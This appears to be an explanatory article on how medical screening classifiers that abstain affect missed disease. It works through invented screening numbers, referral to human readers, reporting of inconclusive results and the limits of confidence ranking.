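# Abstention and missed disease in medical screening classifiers

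## What does it mean for a screening classifier to abstain?

Medical screening means testing large numbers of people without symptoms to find the few who have a disease. For example, eye services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and breast programmes take X-ray images called mammograms. Because few of the people screened have the disease, the staff who read these images spend most of their time on normal ones, and developers have built classifiers to take over part of that work. A screening classifier is a program that takes in an image or other test result and labels the person positive (disease likely) or negative (disease unlikely). A classifier that can abstain gives neither label in some cases, and a human reader usually then decides.

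### Few sick among many well

Most people who take a screening test will never develop the condition, so the UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) sets a higher standard of evidence for screening than for many other kinds of health care. In Wilson and Jungner's 1968 definition, cited in WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a screening test sorts apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. It does not provide a diagnosis, and people with a positive or suspicious result go on to a physician. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares the test to a sieve that most people pass through, with those who remain offered further investigation.

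The sorting can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a positive result in a healthy person, who then has unnecessary tests and may become anxious. According to WHO, this anxiety can last three years or longer in some people. A false negative is a negative result in a person who has the disease and is wrongly reassured. That person or their doctor may then ignore important symptoms, which delays the diagnosis, according to WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022). Further tests usually reveal a false positive, but people with negative results don't have further tests, so a false negative can go unnoticed until symptoms appear or the next screening is due.

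Four measures describe how often each outcome occurs. To illustrate them, suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The prevalence (the share of screened people who have the disease) is therefore 1%. The classifier labels 90 of the 100 diseased people positive, along with 990 of the 9,900 healthy people.

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the test labels positive: 90 of 100, or 90%.
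- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test labels negative: 8,910 of 9,900, also 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right: 90 of 1,080, or about 8%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right: 8,910 of 8,920, or 99.9%.

The predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. In a clinic where 500 of 10,000 people have the disease, the same classifier's positive results are right 32% of the time instead of 8%, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Negative results become slightly less reliable as the disease becomes more common.

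When a disease is rare, a bad classifier can also have high overall accuracy. A program that labelled all 10,000 people negative would be correct for 99% of them but would miss everyone with the disease, whereas the classifier above is correct for only 90%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018), in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, criticize overall accuracy for this reason and object that most abstention methods are still designed to improve it. In screening, missed cases and false alarms have to be counted separately.

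### From two answers to three

A classifier usually produces a score, for example between 0 and 1, with higher values for images that look more like disease. A threshold turns the score into a label. Because the scores of healthy and diseased people overlap, no threshold separates the two groups completely, and moving it to reduce missed disease increases false alarms, and vice versa. The table gives the scores in the imaginary programme.

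| Score | Diseased people | Healthy people | Answer with one threshold, at 0.4 | Answer with two thresholds, at 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4 | 7,920 | Negative | Negative |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 990 | Negative | Abstain |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 792 | Positive | Abstain |
| Above 0.6 | 70 | 198 | Positive | Positive |

With a single threshold at 0.4, the classifier misses 10 diseased people and gives 990 healthy people a positive result. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would reduce the misses to 4 but increase the false positives to 1,980. Raising it to 0.6 would reduce the false positives to 198 but increase the misses to 30.

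A classifier with two thresholds can abstain. For example, it could answer "negative" for scores below 0.2 and "positive" for scores above 0.6, and abstain in between. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, describe a medical system that identifies some patients as healthy and some as at high risk, and refers the uncertain ones to a specialist. They show mathematically that a classifier that must always answer may be unable to keep both the rate of missed disease and the rate of false alarms below a programme's limits. Allowing it to abstain can bring both rates within those limits, but leaves some cases unanswered.

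The abstention rate is the share of all screened cases on which the classifier abstains. Here it is 1,808 of 10,000, or 18%. Coverage is the remaining share, 82%. Among these answered cases, a positive result is now right 26% of the time instead of 8%, and about one negative result in 2,000 is wrong instead of one in 900. But the classifier by itself now finds 70 diseased people instead of 90, and another 26 diseased people are still waiting for an answer. Its sensitivity has risen if those 26 are excluded from the calculation, and fallen if they are counted as missed.

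In this example, an abstention tells a person almost nothing about whether they have the disease. Of the 1,808 abstained cases, 1.4% have it, compared with 1% of everyone screened. Uncertain cases in screening tend to have low probabilities of disease like this one, so a rule borrowed from other settings can miss them. One common rule abstains when the predicted probability of disease is near 0.5. Alexandari and colleagues point out that if one person in ten is diseased, a well-calibrated model (one whose predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies) will predict 0.1 for somebody about whom it has no information. If one in a hundred is diseased, it will predict 0.01.

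Abstention does not catch every error either. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks its cases perfectly, so that it abstains on every case it would get wrong before any it would get right. The single-threshold classifier above makes 1,000 errors, and with a perfect ranking it could abstain on exactly those 1,000 people and be right about everybody else. The classifier with two thresholds abstains on 1,808 people, including 1,010 it would have classified correctly, and still makes 202 errors. Of these, 198 are false positives and 4 are confident misses, meaning diseased people whom the classifier calls negative without abstaining. Probably nobody would look at those 4 people's images again.

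The idea of abstaining is older than medical software. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to error, rejection and correct recognition. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out an optimum rule for rejecting, in which the penalty for a rejection determines how sure the machine must be before it gives an answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the field "selective classification" and defined a classifier's risk as its average loss on the cases it accepts. Risk must always be read together with coverage because, as they remark, a classifier that rejects everything trivially achieves zero risk.

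### Three designs

Screening programmes use "abstain" and similar terms for arrangements that differ in what triggers them and which mistakes they can prevent.

The two thresholds above are an example of abstaining on doubtful scores: the classifier examines the image, and its own output determines whether it gives an answer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and traces it to two causes. Healthy and diseased cases may look alike in the data, perhaps because the measurement leaves out whatever would distinguish them, or the type of model may be too simple to capture a difference that is there. More training images would not fix either problem. The design also relies on the classifier's confidence being a fair guide to its correctness, and a diseased person with a very low score is still cleared as healthy.

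Abstaining on poor images works differently, because a quality check can stop them before the classifier produces any score for disease. A blurred or badly exposed image may be ungradable, meaning that software or a human grader judges it too poor to assess. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the general form of such a check, a separate filter that passes on only the inputs it accepts. Designers typically use these filters for novelty rejection, which means refusing inputs too unlike the training data, for instance because a sensor has broken. Poor quality and novelty overlap but are not the same, since a blurred photograph is not novel to a model trained on many of them. A filter lets staff see why a case got no answer. However, it doesn't detect the classifier's mistakes, so it can pass a sharp image of an early, faint lesion that the classifier may then miss with full confidence. Many programmes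 would want both kinds of abstention, in which case the abstention rate has to include both groups.

In rule-out triage, the software declares cases below a single threshold negative and sends all the others to human readers. With the threshold at 0.2, the software in the imaginary programme would declare 7,924 cases negative and leave 2,076 for people to read, including 96 of the 100 diseased. Because it never calls anyone positive, it cannot raise a false alarm or find disease by itself. Its only possible error is a confident miss, and there are 4. Whether this is "really" abstention is partly a matter of words, but it fits the definition because the software gives neither answer on the cases it passes on. In practice, a two-sided classifier would label the 268 people with high scores positive without human review, while rule-out triage has a person read their cases first.

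Some ordinary screening programmes already use a process that resembles rule-out triage. According to WHO, they set a very sensitive threshold, accept many false positives, and then give everyone who tests positive a more specific second test. That test adds new information about the patient, whereas the reader in rule-out triage may have only the image that the software had, so the gain depends on the reader seeing more in it than the software did.

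### After the classifier abstains

An abstention settles nothing about the patient, and what comes of it depends on the next step.

Most of the technical literature assumes that when a classifier abstains, the case goes to a human expert, which is called referral. In the imaginary programme, these expert readers would receive 1,808 cases, 26 of them diseased, or about one in seventy. They would have to find 20 of the 26 for the programme to match the 90 diseased people that the single-threshold classifier found alone. The programme would do clearly better than that classifier if the readers found 25, but worse if they found 15, even though every figure for the answered cases has improved.

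A programme can also repeat the test. This makes sense for a poor image, since the next photograph may be sharp, but it helps less with a doubtful score. If healthy and diseased people look alike in this kind of image, a second one will probably leave the same doubt, and a different test would be better.

Direct recall skips the reading and calls every abstained person back for further tests. All 26 diseased people then have a chance of a diagnosis, but 1,782 healthy people are also recalled, on top of the 198 whom the classifier wrongly labelled positive. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as a positive result, and the total of 1,980 healthy people recalled is the same as a single low threshold at 0.2 would have produced.

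Sometimes an abstention leads to no follow-up. The referral gets lost, the person does not come back for the second photograph, or a patient who isn't told of an abnormality assumes there is none. If none of the 26 diseased people among the abstained cases are followed up, the programme misses them as well as the 4 confident misses. That makes 30 missed people, compared with 10 for the classifier with one threshold.

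A programme using the same 10,000 scores and the same two thresholds can therefore miss 30 cases, or only 4 if later steps find every case among the undecided people. The classifier's performance on the people it classifies is identical either way. Abstention makes results more reliable for people with a clear score, while the others face a wait, a second visit or assessment by a reader whose skill and workload are not reflected in the classifier's figures.

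## How can more abstention lower sensitivity?

If a classifier abstains on a diseased person it would have called positive, somebody else has to find the disease. If it would have missed the person anyway, abstaining loses nothing, and somebody else may still find the disease. More abstention can therefore raise or lower the number of diseased people a programme finds, and that number can drop even while the classifier's own error rate improves.

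### Counting the cases without an answer

Suppose another programme also screens 10,000 people, 100 of them diseased. When the classifier has to answer every case, it finds 90 of the 100 and raises 990 false alarms. When allowed to abstain, it does so on 3,000 cases, including 40 diseased people, 32 of whom it would have found if it had to answer. Among the cases it still answers, it finds 58 of the other 60 diseased people and raises only 100 false alarms.

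| Classifier's output | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 58 | 100 | 158 |
| Abstains | 40 | 2,960 | 3,000 |
| Negative | 2 | 6,840 | 6,842 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity of this classifier depends on what an analyst does with the middle row.

| Treatment of the 3,000 abstentions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Programme that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid them | 90 of 100 (90%) | 8,910 of 9,900 (90%) | The classifier answers every case |
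| Leave them out | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 6,840 of 6,940 (98.6%) | None; describes only the people who got an answer |
| Count them as positive | 98 of 100 (98%) | 6,840 of 9,900 (69.1%) | Every abstained person goes for further tests |
| Count them as negative | 58 of 100 (58%) | 9,800 of 9,900 (99.0%) | Nobody follows up the abstained people |
| Count them all as errors | 58 of 100 (58%) | 6,840 of 9,900 (69.1%) | None; a worst case for both measures |

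Answered-case sensitivity, which leaves out the abstentions, is 96.7%. It is higher than the original 90% because it excludes 8 of the 10 misses but only 32 of the 90 successes. The classifier has not become better at recognizing disease, and the 58 people it finds were among the 90 it found before. Answered-case sensitivity rises only when the classifier would have done worse on the diseased people it abstains on than on diseased people in general. If it would have found 38 of the 40 diseased people it abstained on, only 52 of its 90 successes would have remained in the calculation, and answered-case sensitivity would have fallen to 87%.

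Answered-case sensitivity is the right figure for deciding whether the classifier's negative answers can go out without a human check, because it compares the 2 confident misses with the number of diseased people who got an answer. Reports of it should also include the abstention rate, here 30%, and the number of diseased people among the abstained cases. It is also based on fewer patients. With 58 of 60 diseased people detected, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 89% to 99%.

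Automated sensitivity is 58%. This is the right figure for a clinic with no reader to review abstentions, and for a manager who wants to know how much of the disease the software finds by itself. It cannot rise when the same classifier abstains more, because abstaining on a case it would have missed does not detect the disease.

Counting abstentions as positive suits a programme with direct recall. The classifier and the recall rule together then send 98 of the 100 diseased people for further tests, but they also send 3,060 healthy people, three times as many as the classifier sent without abstaining. A seller who combined this 98% sensitivity with the 99% specificity from the row below would be assuming that somebody resolves all 3,000 abstained cases correctly.

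Machine-learning research usually measures a classifier's risk only on the cases it answers. By this measure, if every error counts the same, risk in the example falls from 10% to 1.5%. Developers set a minimum coverage to stop the classifier from rejecting too many cases, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes. Comparisons between abstention rules also need equal coverage, because a classifier can nearly always lower its measured risk by declining the harder cases. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), a study of software that reads heart rhythms in defibrillators, makes each competing rule abstain on the same number of recordings before comparing their errors. Its own rule had the lowest error rate in all twelve test conditions, though its lead over the strongest competitor was only 3%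 to 11% of that rate.

Comparing screening classifiers at equal coverage isn't enough, because they can still leave very different amounts of disease for someone else to find. Two classifiers can each abstain on 3,000 of 10,000 people, with 40 diseased people among one classifier's abstentions and 15 among the other's.

### What the human readers have to achieve

In most designs a person reads the abstained cases, an arrangement that none of the rows above describes. System sensitivity covers it by adding the diseased people whom the classifier flags to those whom readers find afterwards:

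System sensitivity = a + r × h × f

- a is the share of all diseased people whom the classifier calls positive, in other words its automated sensitivity.
- r is the share of all diseased people on whom it abstains.
- h is the share of diseased people whom readers find among the abstained cases they read.
- f is the share of the abstained diseased people whose cases somebody actually reads.

In the example, a is 0.58 and r is 0.40, so of every 100 people with the disease, the classifier flags 58 and abstains on 40. (The overall abstention rate is only 30%, but r is higher because the classifier abstains more often on diseased people than on healthy ones.) If readers review all the abstained cases and detect 85% of the disease in them, they find 34 of the 40. This brings the total to 92, and the programme does better than the classifier did alone. But if one in ten of the 40 never gets a reading,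 readers see only 36 and find 30.6 on average. System sensitivity is then 88.6%, below the 90% that the classifier reached alone.

The break-even point follows from the same formula. Let m be the classifier's own sensitivity on the diseased people it abstains on, which is 32 of 40, or 0.80. Without abstention the programme finds a + r × m of the disease. Subtracting this from system sensitivity gives the change that abstention brings:

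Gain or loss = r × (h × f − m)

Abstention raises sensitivity when h × f is greater than m and lowers it when h × f is smaller. If readers see every case on which the classifier abstains, they need to find more than 80% of the disease in those cases. That is below the classifier's overall sensitivity of 90% because they replace it only on harder cases, where its sensitivity is only 80%. If a tenth of those cases go unread, readers need to find more than about 89% of the disease in the cases they read. If they find 85%, sensitivity is lower than it would have been without abstention once more than about 6% of the 40 cases go unread.

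| Readers' sensitivity on abstained cases (h) | All read (f = 1) | 90% read | 80% read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 85% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| 95% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 88.4% |

In the last column, the programme's sensitivity is below 90% even with excellent readers. A programme manager choosing between better readers and fewer lost cases can use the table to compare the two, but would need to measure h and f in their own programme. Later sections cover what is known about both values.

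The formula can give the wrong result if h or f is estimated from the wrong cases. Readers' sensitivity on ordinary cases may be too high a value for h, because abstained cases may be harder for people too. The value of f covers only the diseased people among the abstained cases, so if 95% of all abstained people get a reading but the diseased ones drop out more often, f is lower than 0.95. The break-even rule also assumes that allowing abstention doesn't change the classifier's answers on the cases it still answers. This holds when developers only add thresholds, but not necessarily when they retrain the model.

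Programmes may also refer cases to reduce false alarms. Suppose the readers are exactly at break-even, finding 32 of the 40, and wrongly call 10% of the 2,960 healthy people positive. The programme then finds the same 90 diseased people as before, but false alarms drop from 990 to 396. Many programmes would choose this result, and some might accept a slightly lower sensitivity to get it.

In rule-out triage the classifier never calls anyone positive, so a is zero and system sensitivity is r × h × f. The natural comparison is with people reading every case, since the software replaces that work. The programme misses diseased people whom the software clears but a reader would have found, and it can make up for this loss only if readers perform better when they have fewer cases to read.

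### When the classifier abstains too much

The break-even rule applies to each added group of abstained cases as well as to the total. Developers who widen the range of scores for abstention normally start with the cases whose scores are most uncertain, then add cases the classifier handles better. The classifier's own sensitivity therefore tends to be higher on each added group, so readers need a higher sensitivity to improve on it.

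Suppose the developers raise the number of abstentions from 3,000 to 5,000. The additional 2,000 cases include 20 diseased people, 19 of whom the classifier would have found. Automated sensitivity falls from 58% to 39%, and r rises to 0.60. If readers see every abstained case and still find 85% of the diseased people, system sensitivity is 0.39 + 0.51, or 90%. The change loses two detections, which cancels the gain from sending the first 40 diseased people to readers, even though answered-case sensitivity rises again, from 96.7% to 97.5%. Readers would probably do better on these 20 easier cases than on the first 40, but they would have to find 19 of them to avoid a loss.

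Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, found a turning point of this kind with real doctors. They used 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, and treated the diagnosis from tissue samples as correct. Sixty-six doctors, half with more than five years' experience, took part, and about 14 of them assessed each examination, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if any given patient had gone to a doctor instead of the software. They trained seven types of model, all built on ResNet50, an image-recognition network that was already several years old. Each model answered when its certainty was above a threshold and otherwise passed the patient to a doctor.

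At every threshold, the study counted the model's and the doctors' mistakes together. This joint error rate equals the model's error rate at full coverage and the doctors' at zero coverage. If the model's certainty were random, the joint error rate would follow a straight line between these two points. With a useful measure of certainty, the right mixture of model and doctors made fewer errors than either alone, and referring more patients beyond that point raised the error rate again. Doctors also made more mistakes on the patients about whom the model was uncertain. They still did better than the model on those patients, but not on the ones about whom it was confident.

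The best amount of referral differed widely between models. Konuk and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. With one method, which trains a group of varied networks together, F1 peaked when the model answered 60% of cases. With another, which only rescales a single network's probabilities, it peaked at 95%, so doctors needed to see one patient in twenty. On images from ultrasound machines that were not in the training data, systems combining doctors and software scored about 4% higher than either alone and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. In general, though, doctors had to read more cases to reach the best balance at unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines, and the researchers warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new setting.

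These 2024 results come from older networks and patients who already had tumours, so the exact percentages don't transfer to screening with current software. The test set for familiar hospitals had only 278 patients. Each peak is also the best result across all thresholds, so a programme that has to fix its threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The finding that a peak exists applies more widely, because it requires only that doctors do better than the model on some cases and worse on others.

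A joint error rate or F1 score can still hide missed disease, just as overall accuracy can when few people are sick. In the example with 3,000 abstentions, a tenth of the abstained cases go unread and readers find 85% of the disease in the rest. If readers again call 10% of healthy people positive, false alarms and missed cases together fall from 1,000 with the classifier alone to fewer than 400, and F1 rises from 0.15 to 0.32. But the programme finds fewer diseased people than the classifier did.

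### How studies should report inconclusive results

Medical tests produced inconclusive results long before anyone used classifiers. A biopsy needle may bring up no cells, or a blood value may fall between the normal and abnormal ranges. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, which explains reporting rules for diagnostic studies, cites frequencies of up to 40% for inconclusive results. Diagnostic studies usually compare a test with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease. They sort patients into a 2×2 table by test result (positive or negative) and reference standard (diseased or healthy), which leaves no place for an inconclusive test result.

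Many researchers don't mention these results. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported inconclusive or missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across the reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers interpreted the reporting rule differently.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend a 3×2 table with a row for inconclusive results between the positive and negative ones, like the first table in this section. They would use that row only for valid inconclusive results, where the test worked but its outcome was unclear and repeating it would probably give the same outcome. They would count invalid results, such as those from a contaminated urine sample, separately and give their causes. Under this scheme, a doubtful score from a classifier would go in the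 middle row, and an ungradable image would be counted outside the table.

Shinkins and colleagues give the example of a CT scan of the urinary tract for bladder cancer. Of 148 patients with cancer, the scan was positive in 130, inconclusive in 10 and negative in 8. Of 599 without cancer, it was positive in 1, inconclusive in 101 and negative in 497. Leaving out the inconclusive scans gives a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of nearly 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%. But patients with inconclusive scans would still have needed a camera examination of the bladder, as would those with positive scans. Counting inconclusive scans as positive therefore matches what doctors would do, and it gives a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 58%. If the patients with inconclusive scans had gone home instead, the scan would have found only 130 of the 148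 cancers, or 88%. Shinkins and colleagues conclude that no single method of analysis is best, and that researchers should choose the one that matches how clinics will use the test.

*Intention to diagnose* is a stricter approach that counts an inconclusive result as a false negative if the person has the disease and as a false positive if they don't. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, applied it to studies that compared coronary CT angiography with conventional angiography, the reference standard. Coronary CT angiography is a scan for narrowed heart arteries that sometimes gives images doctors cannot evaluate. The first author's dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), also reports the results. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients,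 gave enough information for both types of table. Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% with the 2×2 table and 92.7% with intention to diagnose, so the share of diseased patients whom the scan failed to identify rose from about 2% to about 7%.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) argued in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that the lower figure is too pessimistic. They reanalysed the same 26 studies using each counting method.

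| Treatment of scans that doctors could not evaluate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% |

The argument for excluding failed scans assumes that results are "missing at random", meaning that, among people with the same disease status, failed scans would have been right as often as successful ones if they had worked. Excluding the failures then does not distort sensitivity or specificity. In simulations where this assumption held, with a true sensitivity of 70% and a tenth of results missing, exclusion gave an estimate within 1% of the true value, while intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by about 13%.

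The assumption may be reasonable when a laboratory accidentally contaminates a sample, but it is a poor fit for a classifier that abstains because of its own score. In the invented example, the classifier would have found 80% of the diseased people it abstained on, compared with 96.7% of those it answered, and a good abstention rule should produce such a difference. Leaving out the abstained cases then exaggerates how well the classifier would do on everybody. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, describe the same danger for borderline results in general, because dropping them leaves only the clearly healthy and clearly diseased. They also repeat Ma and colleagues' warning that intention to diagnose can bias the estimates too.

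Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Ma and colleagues want to know how accurate the test is when it gives a result. Intention to diagnose measures what a clinic gets from offering the test to everyone, assuming that nothing useful follows an inconclusive result. It treats abstention as a negative result for diseased people and a positive result for healthy ones. No screening programme could do both, so the method works better as a lower bound on accuracy than as a description of a programme. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend it to radiologists as protection against overestimates, and a 2019 meta-analysis, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, had already used it explicitly as a worst case.

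Current reporting rules leave the choice to researchers. In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items to adapt STARD, the established guideline for diagnostic studies, to AI. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers must define and justify their cut-offs or result categories and separate those they fixed in advance from those they explored later. They must also explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, show the flow of participants in a diagram, and tabulate the test results against the reference standard.

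A study can meet all these requirements and still put an answered-case sensitivity of 96.7% in its headline, provided it discloses that it left out the abstentions. If it prints the full 3×2 table, anyone can calculate a and r. Finding m requires the answer the classifier would have given on each abstained case, which developers can easily record. Finding h and f requires following those cases to the human readers, which no item on the checklist covers.

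## Which errors and which patients end up among the abstained cases?

The amount of disease the readers have to find depends on which cases the classifier passes to them. Those cases depend first on how the scores of healthy and diseased people overlap.

### What a band around the threshold removes

A screening classifier's scores usually form two overlapping humps, a large one for healthy people and a much smaller one, at higher scores, for diseased people. Suppose both humps are bell curves of the same width, 100 of 10,000 people have the disease, and the threshold lies midway between the two peaks, where sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The classifier abstains on every score within half a standard deviation of the threshold. (The standard deviation is a measure of how wide a curve is.)

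| Position of the score | Answer without abstention | Diseased people | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the band | Negative | 4 | 7,749 |
| In the band, below the threshold | Negative | 6 | 1,161 |
| In the band, above the threshold | Positive | 12 | 620 |
| Above the band | Positive | 78 | 370 |

The band removes 6 of the 10 misses and 620 of the 990 false alarms. It also removes 1,173 correct answers, nearly two for every mistake it removes. No rule that uses only the score can keep these correct answers while removing the mistakes, because both have the same scores.

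The 4 diseased people below the band are confident misses. Doubling the width of the band would reduce them to about 1, but abstentions would rise from 1,799 to 3,779. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that disease always raises the score at least a little. Some lesions may be so faint that the classifier doesn't respond to them at all. If 5 of the 100 diseased people have such lesions, their scores will be distributed like those of healthy people. On average, about 4 of the 5 will then fall below the narrow band and 3 below the wide one. To abstain on nine in ten of these people, the classifier would also have to abstain on nine in ten healthy people, which would save human readers little work.

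### When the disease is rare

In this example, 18 of the 1,799 abstained cases have the disease, the same 1% rate as among everyone screened, because the band lies midway between the two curves. A rule tuned for overall accuracy puts the band somewhere else.

When one person in a hundred has the disease, even a fairly high score usually belongs to a healthy person. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore calls someone positive only if the score makes disease more likely than not. With the same two curves, it finds 30 of the 100 diseased people and raises 10 false alarms. It can then be set to abstain whenever its answer has less than a 90% chance of being right, which happens when the probability of disease is between 10% and 90%.

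| | Answers every case | Abstains when less than 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 10,000 | 9,814 |
| Diseased people called positive | 30 | 9 |
| Diseased people called negative | 70 | 36 |
| Diseased people without an answer | 0 | 55 |
| False alarms | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Automated sensitivity | 30% | 9% |
| Answered-case sensitivity | 30% | 20% |

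The classifier abstains on fewer than 2% of all cases but on more than half of the diseased people. Nearly all the cases it keeps are easy negatives, so accuracy rises even though both kinds of sensitivity fall. The abstained cases would be a good list for a human reader to review, since 30% of those people have the disease, but the list leaves out 36 diseased people.

The example is extreme, because few programmes would run a classifier that misses 70% of the disease to begin with. A milder form of the problem can arise whenever developers use accuracy alone to choose a confidence measure or an abstention rate.

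Confident answers can also be more reliable than uncertain ones without disease being more common among the abstained cases. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms in which software decided only the examinations it was confident about. AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications* reports that the software had a higher AUC on those examinations than on the uncertain ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. It doesn't depend on how common cancer is, so the result is compatible with cancer being equally common in both groups. A programme has to count the disease among its own abstained cases to find out whether it is concentrated there.

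### How well confidence ranks the cases

Abstention removes cases in order of confidence, starting with the lowest. It removes the right ones if low confidence goes with a high chance of error. Rabanser and Papernot, who compared real systems with a perfect ranking, call the difference between the two the selective-classification gap:

Gap = accuracy with a perfect ranking − actual accuracy, both at the same coverage

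If a classifier is right on 90% of all cases, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to 90%, because all the answered cases can be ones it gets right. Above that coverage, the answered cases must include some errors, and the best possible accuracy is 90% divided by the coverage. The first classifier in this section, with the band midway between the curves, answers 82% of cases and gets 95.4% of them right, a gap of 4.6 percentage points from the 100% that a perfect ranking would give.

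Rabanser and Papernot show mathematically that five sources of error together set an upper limit on the gap.

| Source | What it measures | Possible example in screening |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors that even the best possible rule would make on the answered cases | Early disease that leaves no trace in the photograph |
| Approximation error | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible rule on those cases | A network too simple to pick up tiny bleeds in the retina |
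| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong cases | The classifier clears a faint lesion and abstains on a plainly normal eye |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation from a limited number of test cases | A test set of 10,000 people with only 100 diseased |
| Optimization error and distribution shift | Incomplete training, or new data unlike the training data | A hospital buys a different camera |

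A larger model can reduce the approximation error, and more test cases reduce the statistical noise, though halving the noise takes four times as many cases. The sources of the gap also overlap, because a model that estimates probabilities better will often rank its cases better too, so developers can't always tell which change closed the gap.

People misunderstand ranking error most easily, because recalibration, the usual way to correct confidence values, does little to fix it. Suppose recalibration lowers three confidence values from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60. The new values match the classifier's actual accuracy more closely, but their order is the same, so at any given coverage the classifier abstains on the same people as before.

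Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration, made the confidence values much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. It can change the confidence ranking of a few cases when there are many categories, but not when there are only two, diseased and healthy. Histogram binning gives all the cases within a range the same confidence, so the choice among them becomes more or less random. Averaging five separately trained networks, called a deep ensemble, reduced the gap most, because the networks disagree on some cases where a single network would be confident. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a variant that takes less computation because it combines versions of one network saved at different points in its training.

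An ensemble might catch some faint lesions this way, but only if at least one of its networks responds to them. If all the networks learned from images in which nobody had marked such lesions, they will probably all be confident and wrong.

Developers can check for ranking error by training a second model to predict which cases the classifier will get wrong. If the second model predicts the errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, a better ranking of the cases is possible, and the second model's predictions show where the current ranking is wrong.

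The gap between actual and ideal accuracy also widened when the data changed. Rabanser and Papernot used Camelyon17, a set of tissue scans for detecting cancer in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. On the new hospital's scans, the classifier made more of its errors with high confidence. Abstention may therefore give a screening programme less protection at a new site, especially one where conditions differ greatly from those in the training data.

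For screening, the gap's main weakness is that it treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, a limit that Rabanser and Papernot state themselves. A program that called everyone negative and abstained on exactly the 100 diseased people would have no gap at 99% coverage, but it would detect no cases.

### When more abstention keeps raising accuracy

A programme that raises its confidence threshold expects accuracy on the answered cases to rise. Each increase drops a band of the least confident cases. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) shows that accuracy never falls if every such band is, on average, no more accurate than the cases above it. Dropping a more accurate band lowers accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier answers 1,000 cases, 900 of them correctly, and a higher threshold drops 200 cases, of which 190 were correct. That leaves 710 correct answers out of 800,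 so accuracy falls from 90% to 89%.

Doku calls the theorem straightforward and sees its value as a test that developers can run on held-out data (cases not used in training) before they turn on abstention. They sort the cases into bands by confidence and look for any band that is more accurate than the bands above it. For a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV database to 12 care pathways, accuracy rose through all five bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. The model passed the test but still wasn't very useful. It was right 35% of the time when it answered every case, and it had to abstain on 92% of the stays to reach 86% accuracy.

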